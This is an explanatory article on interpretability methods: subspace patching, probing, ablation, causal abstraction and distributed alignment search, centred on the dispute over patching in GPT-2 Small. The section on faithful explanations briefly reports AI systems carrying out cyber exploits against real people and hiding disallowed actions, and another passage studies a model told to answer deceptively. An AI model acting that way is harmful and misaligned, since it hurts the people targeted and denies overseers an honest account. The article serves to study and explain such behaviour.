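# Causal Interventions and Faithful Explanations of Neural Networks: The Dispute over Subspaces

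## Internal states, subspaces and patching

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Designers choose a network's architecture, but the training process sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does, and nobody can work out the network's algorithm just by reading them. But researchers can record everything the network computes. For each input, every place inside the network produces a list of numbers, called an activation or a state. Researchers can also overwrite part of that list mid-run and let the computation continue. If the output changes, the overwritten part had some influence on it.

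Many causal claims about language models rest on experiments of this type, and one version of them has been disputed since 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that when a search procedure chooses which part of the state to overwrite, the change can succeed through a route the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that such cases are ordinary facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. Both sides start from the same linear algebra and argue largely over the same language model, GPT-2 Small.

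### Faithful and plausible explanations

The demand for causal explanations has recently become more practical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards safety work that might be useful within 6 to 18 months. AI systems had by then carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know what had caused this behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Lindsey reports a growing concern that more of the computation now happens outside that text. Investigators would have to examine the model's internal states to explain that computation, and if they identify the wrong internal cause, they may try to fix something that had no part in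 the behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These explanations would not reflect how the model reached its output, but users would make better decisions because they would trust the predictions whose explanations looked better.

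People cannot be asked to judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Correct predictions are not enough either, because a explanation can predict an output without describing how it was produced. Long multiplication on paper predicts what a pocket calculator will display, but the chip works differently. Interventions are attractive because they test an explanation against the network's own output instead of relying on what people find plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs.

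### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. The sum starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each component in each layer then computes something from the current sum and adds the result, which stays there unless a later component cancels it.

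One of the two kinds of component, the attention head, moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. The head then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current position. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each layer.

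The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3072 numbers, passes each of these through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection W_out, to get back to 768. Each of the 3072 intermediate values is a neuron, and its contribution to the stream is its value times one fixed column of W_out. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and from these into probabilities for the next token. (GPT-2 also rescales the stream before each component uses it. The scale varies little between inputs, and most of the arguments treat it as constant.)

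### Directions as units of explanation

To intervene on a network, a researcher must choose a layer, token position and component, and may also need to choose which part of the state there to change. Neurons are an obvious candidate, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. Nothing similar distinguishes the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the entire stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of coordinates in fixed proportions.

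The search relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that became popular in 2022, the hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of states. An early hint came from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman", which suggested that one fixed offset stood for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, against five up to the end of 2022, and find that the papers do not all mean the same thing by it. The strong version, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 Small arranges the days of the week. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, is nearly unfalsifiable, because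 finding a feature that is represented differently does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim name one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of inputs. The claims in the dispute over subspaces are of this local kind.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A feature may be a fixed offset added to a state, a set of weights for reading a property off the state, or one term in a sum of many feature directions, as in superposition. It may also need a subspace of several dimensions, as the circle of weekdays needs two. If the hypothesis allows such features, the circle is evidence only against its one-dimensional version.

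In 2026, researchers again questioned whether they need to search for hidden directions at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also signed the 2024 reply, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to re-express a state as a few active features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. These results bear on MLPs much more than on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Even in an MLP, a variable spread over several readable neurons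 would still be a direction in their joint state.

### Nullspace and rowspace

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen vectors. One vector gives a line through the origin, so a direction is a one-dimensional subspace. Projecting a state onto a subspace means finding the nearest point in that subspace. For a line along a vector v of length one, the projection of a state h is (v·h)v, where the dot product v·h is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

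Any matrix defines two perpendicular subspaces of its input space. The nullspace contains the vectors that the matrix maps to zero, and the rowspace contains the vectors perpendicular to all of those. For example, the single-row matrix W = (3, 4) turns a state (a, b) into the number 3a + 4b. Its rowspace is the line along r = (0.6, 0.8). Its nullspace is the line along n = (0.8, −0.6), because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

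The state h = (2, 1) gives the output 10. Its dot product with r is 2 and with n is 1, so it splits into 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and n = (0.8, −0.6). The first part gives an output of 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and the second gives 0. Moving the state five units along n, to (6, −2), leaves the output at 10.

The same split exists in GPT-2 Small on a larger scale. The MLP's down-projection maps 3072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space, lie in its nullspace. The hidden state affects the rest of the network only through this projection, so a change confined to the nullspace cannot affect the output. Nearly every direction has a component in both the row space and the nullspace, so these 2304 dimensions do not correspond to 2304 idle neurons. In the small example, the first "neuron" is the direction (1, 0), which equals 0.6r + 0.8n.

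### Patching

Patching, also known as an interchange intervention, runs a model on one input, the base, while replacing some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, the source. Whole-state patching replaces the entire state at a site. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores the state at some site during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored state in place of the usual one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the site matters for recalling where landmarks are. The site may also hold other information, which whole-state patching replaces too.

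Subspace patching replaces only the part of the state that lies in a chosen subspace. Along a single direction v of length one, the rule is

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

To patch a subspace of several dimensions, the researcher adds a term of the same form for each of a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The researcher can choose these vectors from prior knowledge or learn them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method at the centre of the dispute, learns them by gradient descent, adjusting the subspace in small steps until patching it produces the desired output.

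With W = (3, 4) again, a base state of (2, 1) gives an output of 10, and a source state of (1, 3) gives 15. Patching along r replaces the base state's component, r·h_base = 2, with the source state's, r·h_source = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The difference is 1, so the patched state is (2, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8), and the output is 7.8 + 7.2 = 15. This matches the source's output, although the patched state still differs from the source state along n. Patching the base state along n instead moves it to (0.4, 2.2) and leaves the output at 10.

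Patching along the first coordinate, v = (1, 0), changes the state to (1, 1) and the output to 7, which is further from 15 than the original output. The formula uses v both to measure how far the two inputs differ and to set the direction in which the state moves. Here most of the measured difference lay along n, which W maps to zero, but the resulting move had a component along r. Yao and colleagues insist on separating these two uses, because a vector for reading a property and a vector for shifting a state transform differently under a change of coordinates, and equating them requires an added convention about lengths and angles. Subspace patching equates them by construction, and the 2023 objection depends on this.

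### The indirect object identification task

The main test case came from an earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice, so a model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other.

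Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the logit difference ignores every word other than the two names, and the correct name received an average probability of only 49%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, required the model to produce the correct name outright and measured 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object handed over was "the keys". The logit difference is useful for patching because it registers partial effects. A patch meant to make the model answer "John" may lower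 the difference considerably without taking it below zero. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which counts how often the patched output matches that of a hypothesised algorithm, would miss such a shift. The two sides disagree over which measure to trust.

The 2022 study traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before and add a signal about where it occurred. Four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 copy this signal from the second "John" into the residual stream at the last token, "to". There it enters the queries of the Name Mover heads in layers 9 and 10 and shifts their attention from "John" to "Mary". The Name Mover heads then copy the name they attend to into the output.

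The S-Inhibition heads write information about which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Position had the larger effect, since reversing the position information alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name information alone lowered it only to 1.77. Makelov and colleagues treat position as a two-valued variable (the repeated name came first or second) that a single direction could plausibly carry. To test a candidate direction, they patch along it from a source prompt that begins "When John and Mary" into the base prompt above. If the direction carries the position signal, the Name Movers should now avoid "Mary", and the model should answer "John".

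The circuit is a good but incomplete account of the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But disabling all three Name Movers reduced the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

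The study also left the MLPs largely unexamined. Early checks showed that the model still did the task well when any single MLP after the first layer was disabled, but could not do it when all of them were. The omission matters because the layer-8 MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP's hidden state and on the residual stream just after it, expecting to find the position signal in the stream and assuming that the MLP's contribution was negligible. The 2022 experiments make that assumption reasonable, though disabling one MLP at a time could easily miss a contribution that several of them share.

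## Carrying information and being used

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict, from the hidden state of GPT-2 Small's layer-8 MLP, whether the repeated name came first or second. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state contains this information, but the model may not use it when predicting "Mary" or "John".

A state carries information about a variable if a decoder, which is any function of the state alone, can recover the variable's value better than a guess made without the state. The network uses that information if its output depends on it through the network's own later computation. That is, the output changes if someone sets the part of the state that varies with the variable to what it would be for another value and leaves everything else alone. If someone deleted every later layer, the state would still carry the information, but the network would no longer use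 it.

A network can carry information without using it, as the two-number state from the previous section shows. The output of the matrix W = (3, 4) depends on the state's component along r but not on its component along n. Suppose every normal input produces the state h = 2r + Zn, where Z is either 1 or −1, so the only states are (2, 1) and (0.4, 2.2). Taking the dot product with n recovers Z every time, but W turns both states into 10, so the network doesn't use Z. In the dispute over subspaces, n is called a disconnected direction. The component along r is 2 in every state, so it carries no information about Z or anything else, yet raising it to 3 would raise the output to 15. Someone who only watched for changed outputs might wrongly conclude that the network stores a variable along r.

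A direction can influence the output without carrying any information. For the network to use information from a state, the state must carry it, but a particular decoder may still fail to find it. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the network responds to their product. A linear decoder can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a small MLP can compute the product exactly. A researcher using a linear decoder would then report that the state represents the product poorly, even though the network depends on it completely.

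### What probes measure

To build a probe, researchers run a network on labelled inputs, record the state at one site, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one set of weights for each label and picks the label whose weights have the largest dot product with the state. Researchers then test the probe on inputs they left out of training. The network's weights stay fixed, and its later layers have no access to the probe's weights. High accuracy therefore shows that the probe can recover the labelled variable, but not whether any part of the network does.

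A probe's high accuracy may not show much about the state it reads, because a probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while an MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP's extra tenth of a point on the real task could easily come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and control scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking, as ELMo's first layer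 gave slightly better accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the control task because it gives a word the same label in every sentence, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Controls have remained in use despite this objection. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To rule this out, the study shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at its main layers beat this control. A good control makes it more credible that the state carries the variable, but it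 can't show that the network uses the variable, because it doesn't change anything inside the network.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added an intervention to probing. They removed a property from the states of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and checked whether the model could still predict words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, projected the states onto the probe's nullspace, and repeated both steps on the result until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

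A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about broad part-of-speech categories lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT's last step evidently relies on parts of speech but not on phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues add that earlier layers may have used the boundaries, a possibility that removal at the end cannot test.

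The comparison with random directions is essential. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 of the state's 768 dimensions and accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. This is weak evidence because it covers only six properties, and the result for phrase boundaries is stronger. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports the compatible finding that networks encode properties of sentences that their task does not require.

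Later work has mostly tried to make the removal more precise. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), the original procedure deletes other information along with its target. One alternative, mean projection, removes a single direction per class. Another, LEACE, provably removes all linear information about the property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores each method on how completely it changes the target property and how little it disturbs other properties. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean so that a method that does nothing gets no credit for leaving other properties undisturbed.

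### Counting, brackets and truth

Nobody knows in advance which properties BERT should need to predict words. Networks trained on small artificial tasks are easier to judge because the experimenter knows which variables matter for the task.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes, which it did without error. A vision transformer divides an image into squares, treats each as a token, and bases its answer on one extra token, called CLS. Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, A and B, made a copy without B, and patched the state at A's position from one run into the other. Although both images contain A, patching from the original into the copy in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, and patching in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Linear probes recovered the count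 poorly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens more than 90% of the time, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. Probes on the CLS token also passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only near the end. The same patterns held across 20 pairs of images.

The final-layer result is the clearest because the answer depends only on CLS, so after the last attention step a count stored anywhere else cannot reach the output. The middle layers are harder to interpret. When the source image held three objects, patching one shared object's token into a one-object run raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. The token influenced the count but may not have carried it. The probes also had only 750 training images for states of 768 dimensions, and a better decoder might have found more. Huang and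 Chang suggest that attention was still writing to CLS in the middle layers. If so, new information may have overridden the patched count, and the experiment does not rule out that the network used it.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They probed for depth (the number of brackets currently open) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure). The probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional distance subspace did not reduce accuracy either, although removing a random subspace of the same size lowered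 it by about 20 percentage points. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

Depth is the better example, because the distance probe's errors were larger than those from always guessing the average. Even for depth, the conclusion holds only for one site. The probes read the final block's states, after attention has already found the matching bracket, so a removal there would come too late to disturb the search. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that guide attention, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from near 1. Some of that drop may be general damage, since these subspaces covered between an eighth and a half of the available dimensions. Still, the network probably uses the decoded directions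 at a step that the main ablation did not touch.

The gap may also depend on how researchers get from a probe to the parts of the network they remove. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into features, then chose 16 by each of two methods. The geometric method took the features whose directions aligned best with the probe's weights. The activation-aware method also considered how strongly each feature fired on real inputs. Removing the geometric set flipped the model's answer in 6.1% of cases, compared with 17.6% for the activation-aware set and 0.8% for random features. The two chosen sets had only three features in common.

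The paper's title overstates this result. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the entire probe direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, so in this model the direction that carried the information also influenced the answer. They could not identify the responsible features from the probe's weights alone. They tested one model at one layer, and there is no reason to expect the same relationship between carrying information and influencing answers elsewhere. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded hierarchical concepts in all four of the models it examined, but the decoded directions influenced word predictions much less in Qwen3 14B than in two Llama models.

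### Wrong answers from readable states

A probe sometimes recovers the right answer from a network whose output is wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports such a gap for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, using an unusually strict standard for what counts as encoding. The probe must recover the answer supported by the evidence, it must give the opposite answer when a minimally changed question reverses the causal direction, and its controls must stay at chance. Even a gap that meets this standard does not show where the answer was lost, so it does not establish that the network had the answer and lost it while producing the output.

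*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why with a small counterexample. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the network's final state equal Z. The network gives its two possible answers, 0 and 1, the scores (0, Z − 2), which are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The first score is always higher, so the network always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the state is right on all of these errors, but so is a decoder that sees only the scores, because the second score is −1 exactly when Z is 1. The information is therefore lost only when the network picks the larger score.

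Write R for the final state, S for the scores, Ẑ for the chosen answer, and H(Z | R) for the uncertainty about Z that remains once R is known. Since the network computes S from R and Ẑ from S, uncertainty can only grow along the way:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Comparing a probe on R with the chosen answer covers both steps together, so finding out whether information disappears before the scores requires comparing a decoder of R with a decoder of S. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, on a task of recalling which of six listed items belonged to a given name. On 193 errors at the end of training, the decoder of R had no detectable advantage over the decoder of S. The test was weak because the decoders had about 20 training examples per label and were right only 14% and 18% of the time.

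The counterexample is also relevant to the disagreement over how to score patches, because whether the toy network uses Z depends on what counts as its output. If the output is the chosen answer, as in interchange intervention accuracy, the network does not use Z. If the output is the difference between the scores, as in the logit difference, the network does use Z, since the difference is 2 in one case and 1 in the other.

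Correcting the answer by changing the state would not show that the model ordinarily uses the information either. In a separate experiment on the same model, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the state towards the answer that a probe had decoded. This repaired 174 of 271 errors at the end of training, while a random push of the same size repaired 21. The later layers can therefore respond to that direction, but they may not do so in an ordinary run.

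### When a removal has no effect

Ablation, which disables part of a state or replaces it with an uninformative value, can also miss a variable that the network does use. Suppose a state holds two copies of a variable Z, as (Z, Z) with Z equal to 1 or −1, and the network outputs the sign of their sum. Setting either copy to zero does not change the output, and only setting both to zero destroys it. Patching can reveal the dependence that ablating one copy misses, because replacing one copy with the opposite value makes the sum zero.

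The researcher may also have removed the wrong direction. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates text from images and that models trained on both might use when reasoning about space in words. In Chameleon-30B, their first estimates had no causal effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then re-estimated the direction from real images that had passed through the model's own image processing. Removing this new direction from the middle layers lowered accuracy on a spatial task by 33 percentage points more than on a logic task. Their null result for another model, BAGEL, has been more robust. A probe along one direction in its image-understanding pathway reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction, or larger subspaces, did not selectively harm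 spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information there is mixed up with general abilities, which is different from being unused.

A further problem is that other components can compensate for an ablated one. Researchers first noticed this in the backup heads of the indirect object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a toy network that computes y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. The function f gives 0 if x equals u, and gives u otherwise. For an input of 5, x is 5 and f is 0, so the output is 5. If a researcher ablates x by setting it to 0, f becomes 5 and the output stays the same, even though x supplied all of it in the ordinary run.

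McGrath and colleagues found a partial version of this when they ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally reduce the top answer's logit reduced it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly added 10 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for individual heads in many models and on ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

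These results suggest spare parts that start working when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along. They took the neurons that carry most of a model's true-or-false verdict and varied that signal by degrees, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). A spare part should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough. Instead, the contribution E of a typical downstream component r followed a straight line:

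E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 downstream directions in four models, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. They oppose the signal in the intact model, and oppose it less as it shrinks. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all as counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted responses at strengths left out of the fit. This supports a gradual response over a sudden switch, at least within the normal range of the signal and on these two tasks.

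A small ablation effect means something different on each account. If another component takes over after the ablation, the intact network relied on the ablated component for the full 10 units, and the measured loss of 3 is an artefact of the ablation. If another component was already cancelling 7 of the 10 units, the network got a net 3 from the ablated component in every ordinary run, and the ablation measured that correctly. On both accounts the ablated component had been writing 10 units into the residual stream, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the small effect that it was inactive.

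## What it means for a subspace to play the role of a variable

An ablation can show that part of a state matters to the output, but not what that part represents. To claim that a subspace holds a particular variable, such as the position of the repeated name, a researcher must be able to predict the output when the subspace's value is replaced with its value from another input.

This requirement comes from the interventionist account of explanation. Woodward (1997), a philosopher, argued that an explanation should answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions by showing how the outcome depends systematically on the conditions it cites. On this account, X helps explain Y if changing X would change Y in a systematic way. Being able to predict Y from X is not enough. A barometer's needle predicts storms because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings storms, but turning the needle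 by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, training a probe shows what can be predicted from a network's activations, but not whether changing those activations would change the network's output.

The way X changes also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* requires, among other conditions, that a proper intervention on X not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose an experimenter gives some patients a useless drug, and they recover more often than the others because of the placebo effect. Recovery depends on the experimenter's choice of who takes the drug, but the effect passes through the patients' expectations and not through the drug.

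### Mediators

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, defines how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the headaches lead them to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Let x₀ stand for no drug, x₁ for the drug, Z(x) for the aspirin a patient takes under x, and Y for recovery. The natural indirect effect is then the average over patients of

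Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀))

Doctors can rarely measure this because they cannot observe the same patient both on and off the drug, but researchers can run the same network on both inputs. If x₀ is the base input, x₁ the source input and Z the state at a site, the first term is the output of the patched run and the second is the output of the ordinary base run. Whole-state patching therefore measures the natural indirect effect through a site for one pair of inputs.

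The result of an intervention depends on what else stays the same. Pearl describes a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If aspirin does nothing by itself, giving the patient aspirin without the drug has no effect, even though the drug would have failed without aspirin. Similarly, patching one site in a network may do nothing without a matching change at another.

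### Matching an algorithm to a network

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a site, but not what the state there represents. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with an algorithm whose variables have known meanings. The researcher first proposes an alignment, which matches each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network and supplies a function τ for translating the network's values into the algorithm's. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i on the matched parts,

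τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the algorithm, and the two results must agree. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose this relation as an account of what it means for any system to implement an algorithm, with some freedom to redescribe the system's state first. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use a more general version to describe patching, mediation analysis, sparse autoencoders and many other methods in the same terms.

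The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, (a = b) = (c = d). The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One obvious algorithm computes whether a = b and whether c = d, then checks whether the two results match.

A small network adapted from one by Geiger, Harding and Icard implements this algorithm exactly. The objects are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The four neurons in the first hidden layer compute a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c, replacing any negative value with 0. The first two neurons are both 0 exactly when a = b, and the last two are both 0 exactly when c = d. The later layers add the first two neurons to get p and the last two to get q, then output |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), again replacing a negative result with 0. The output is 0 for true and positive for false.

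| Run | Input | First hidden layer | a = b | c = d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (5, 5, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | true | true | 0 (true) |
| Source | (4, 1, 3, 7) | (3, 0, 0, 4) | false | false | 0 (true) |
| Base, patched | (5, 5, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | false | true | 0.03 (false) |

In the algorithm, replacing the base's value of "a = b" with the source's leaves one pair unequal and one equal, so the answer should become false. The corresponding patch in the network copies the first two neurons from the source run, and the network's answer becomes false too. Both inputs give true in an ordinary run, so the patch cannot have succeeded by copying the source's answer. Patching the whole layer would leave the answer true.

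The patch must also cover both neurons. If the source had begun with (1, 4) instead of (4, 1), the difference between a and b would appear only in the second neuron, and copying only the first neuron would change nothing.

After the patch, the state represents the first pair as unequal although the base's first pair is equal, so the network gives the wrong answer. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property.

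### Variables that no neuron holds

Training rarely produces such tidy neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example with two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two neurons, h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8. It correctly computes "p and q" for all four combinations of inputs.

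With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing p with the source's value should make the answer true. Patching h₁ alone gives the state (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the answer stays false. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the answer becomes true. Because p is encoded along this direction rather than in either neuron, a researcher who tested only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not implement the algorithm.

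### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS to find such directions. Earlier methods tried one group of neurons after another, which takes too long in a large network and misses variables spread over overlapping groups.

The researcher begins by choosing a site, an algorithm and one of its variables. A rotation matrix R, which turns the axes of the state space without stretching it, re-expresses the state h as Rh. The researcher reserves k of the new coordinates for the variable. Patching copies those k coordinates from the source, keeps the rest of the base, and rotates the result back:

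h_patched = R⁻¹[(I − D) R h_base + D R h_source]

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is the diagonal matrix with ones in the k reserved places and zeros elsewhere. When k is 1, the formula reduces to the earlier one for patching along a direction v, where v is the reserved row of R.

The algorithm provides the training labels. For each pair of inputs, the researcher swaps the variable in the algorithm and records the output as the counterfactual label c. For the base and source in the table, c is "false". DAS then minimises the loss

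L(R) = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | base input, patched state)

where the sum runs over N pairs and p is the probability that the patched network gives to the label. A pair contributes 0.69 to the sum if that probability is 0.5, and only 0.01 if it is 0.99. Gradient descent adjusts R and nothing else. The network's weights stay frozen, so the search cannot teach the network the task. It can only look for a subspace where copying values has the desired effect.

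The researcher then applies the learned rotation to new pairs and computes the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of outputs that match c. DAS does not set k, so researchers may train a separate rotation for each of several values of k and keep the best, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

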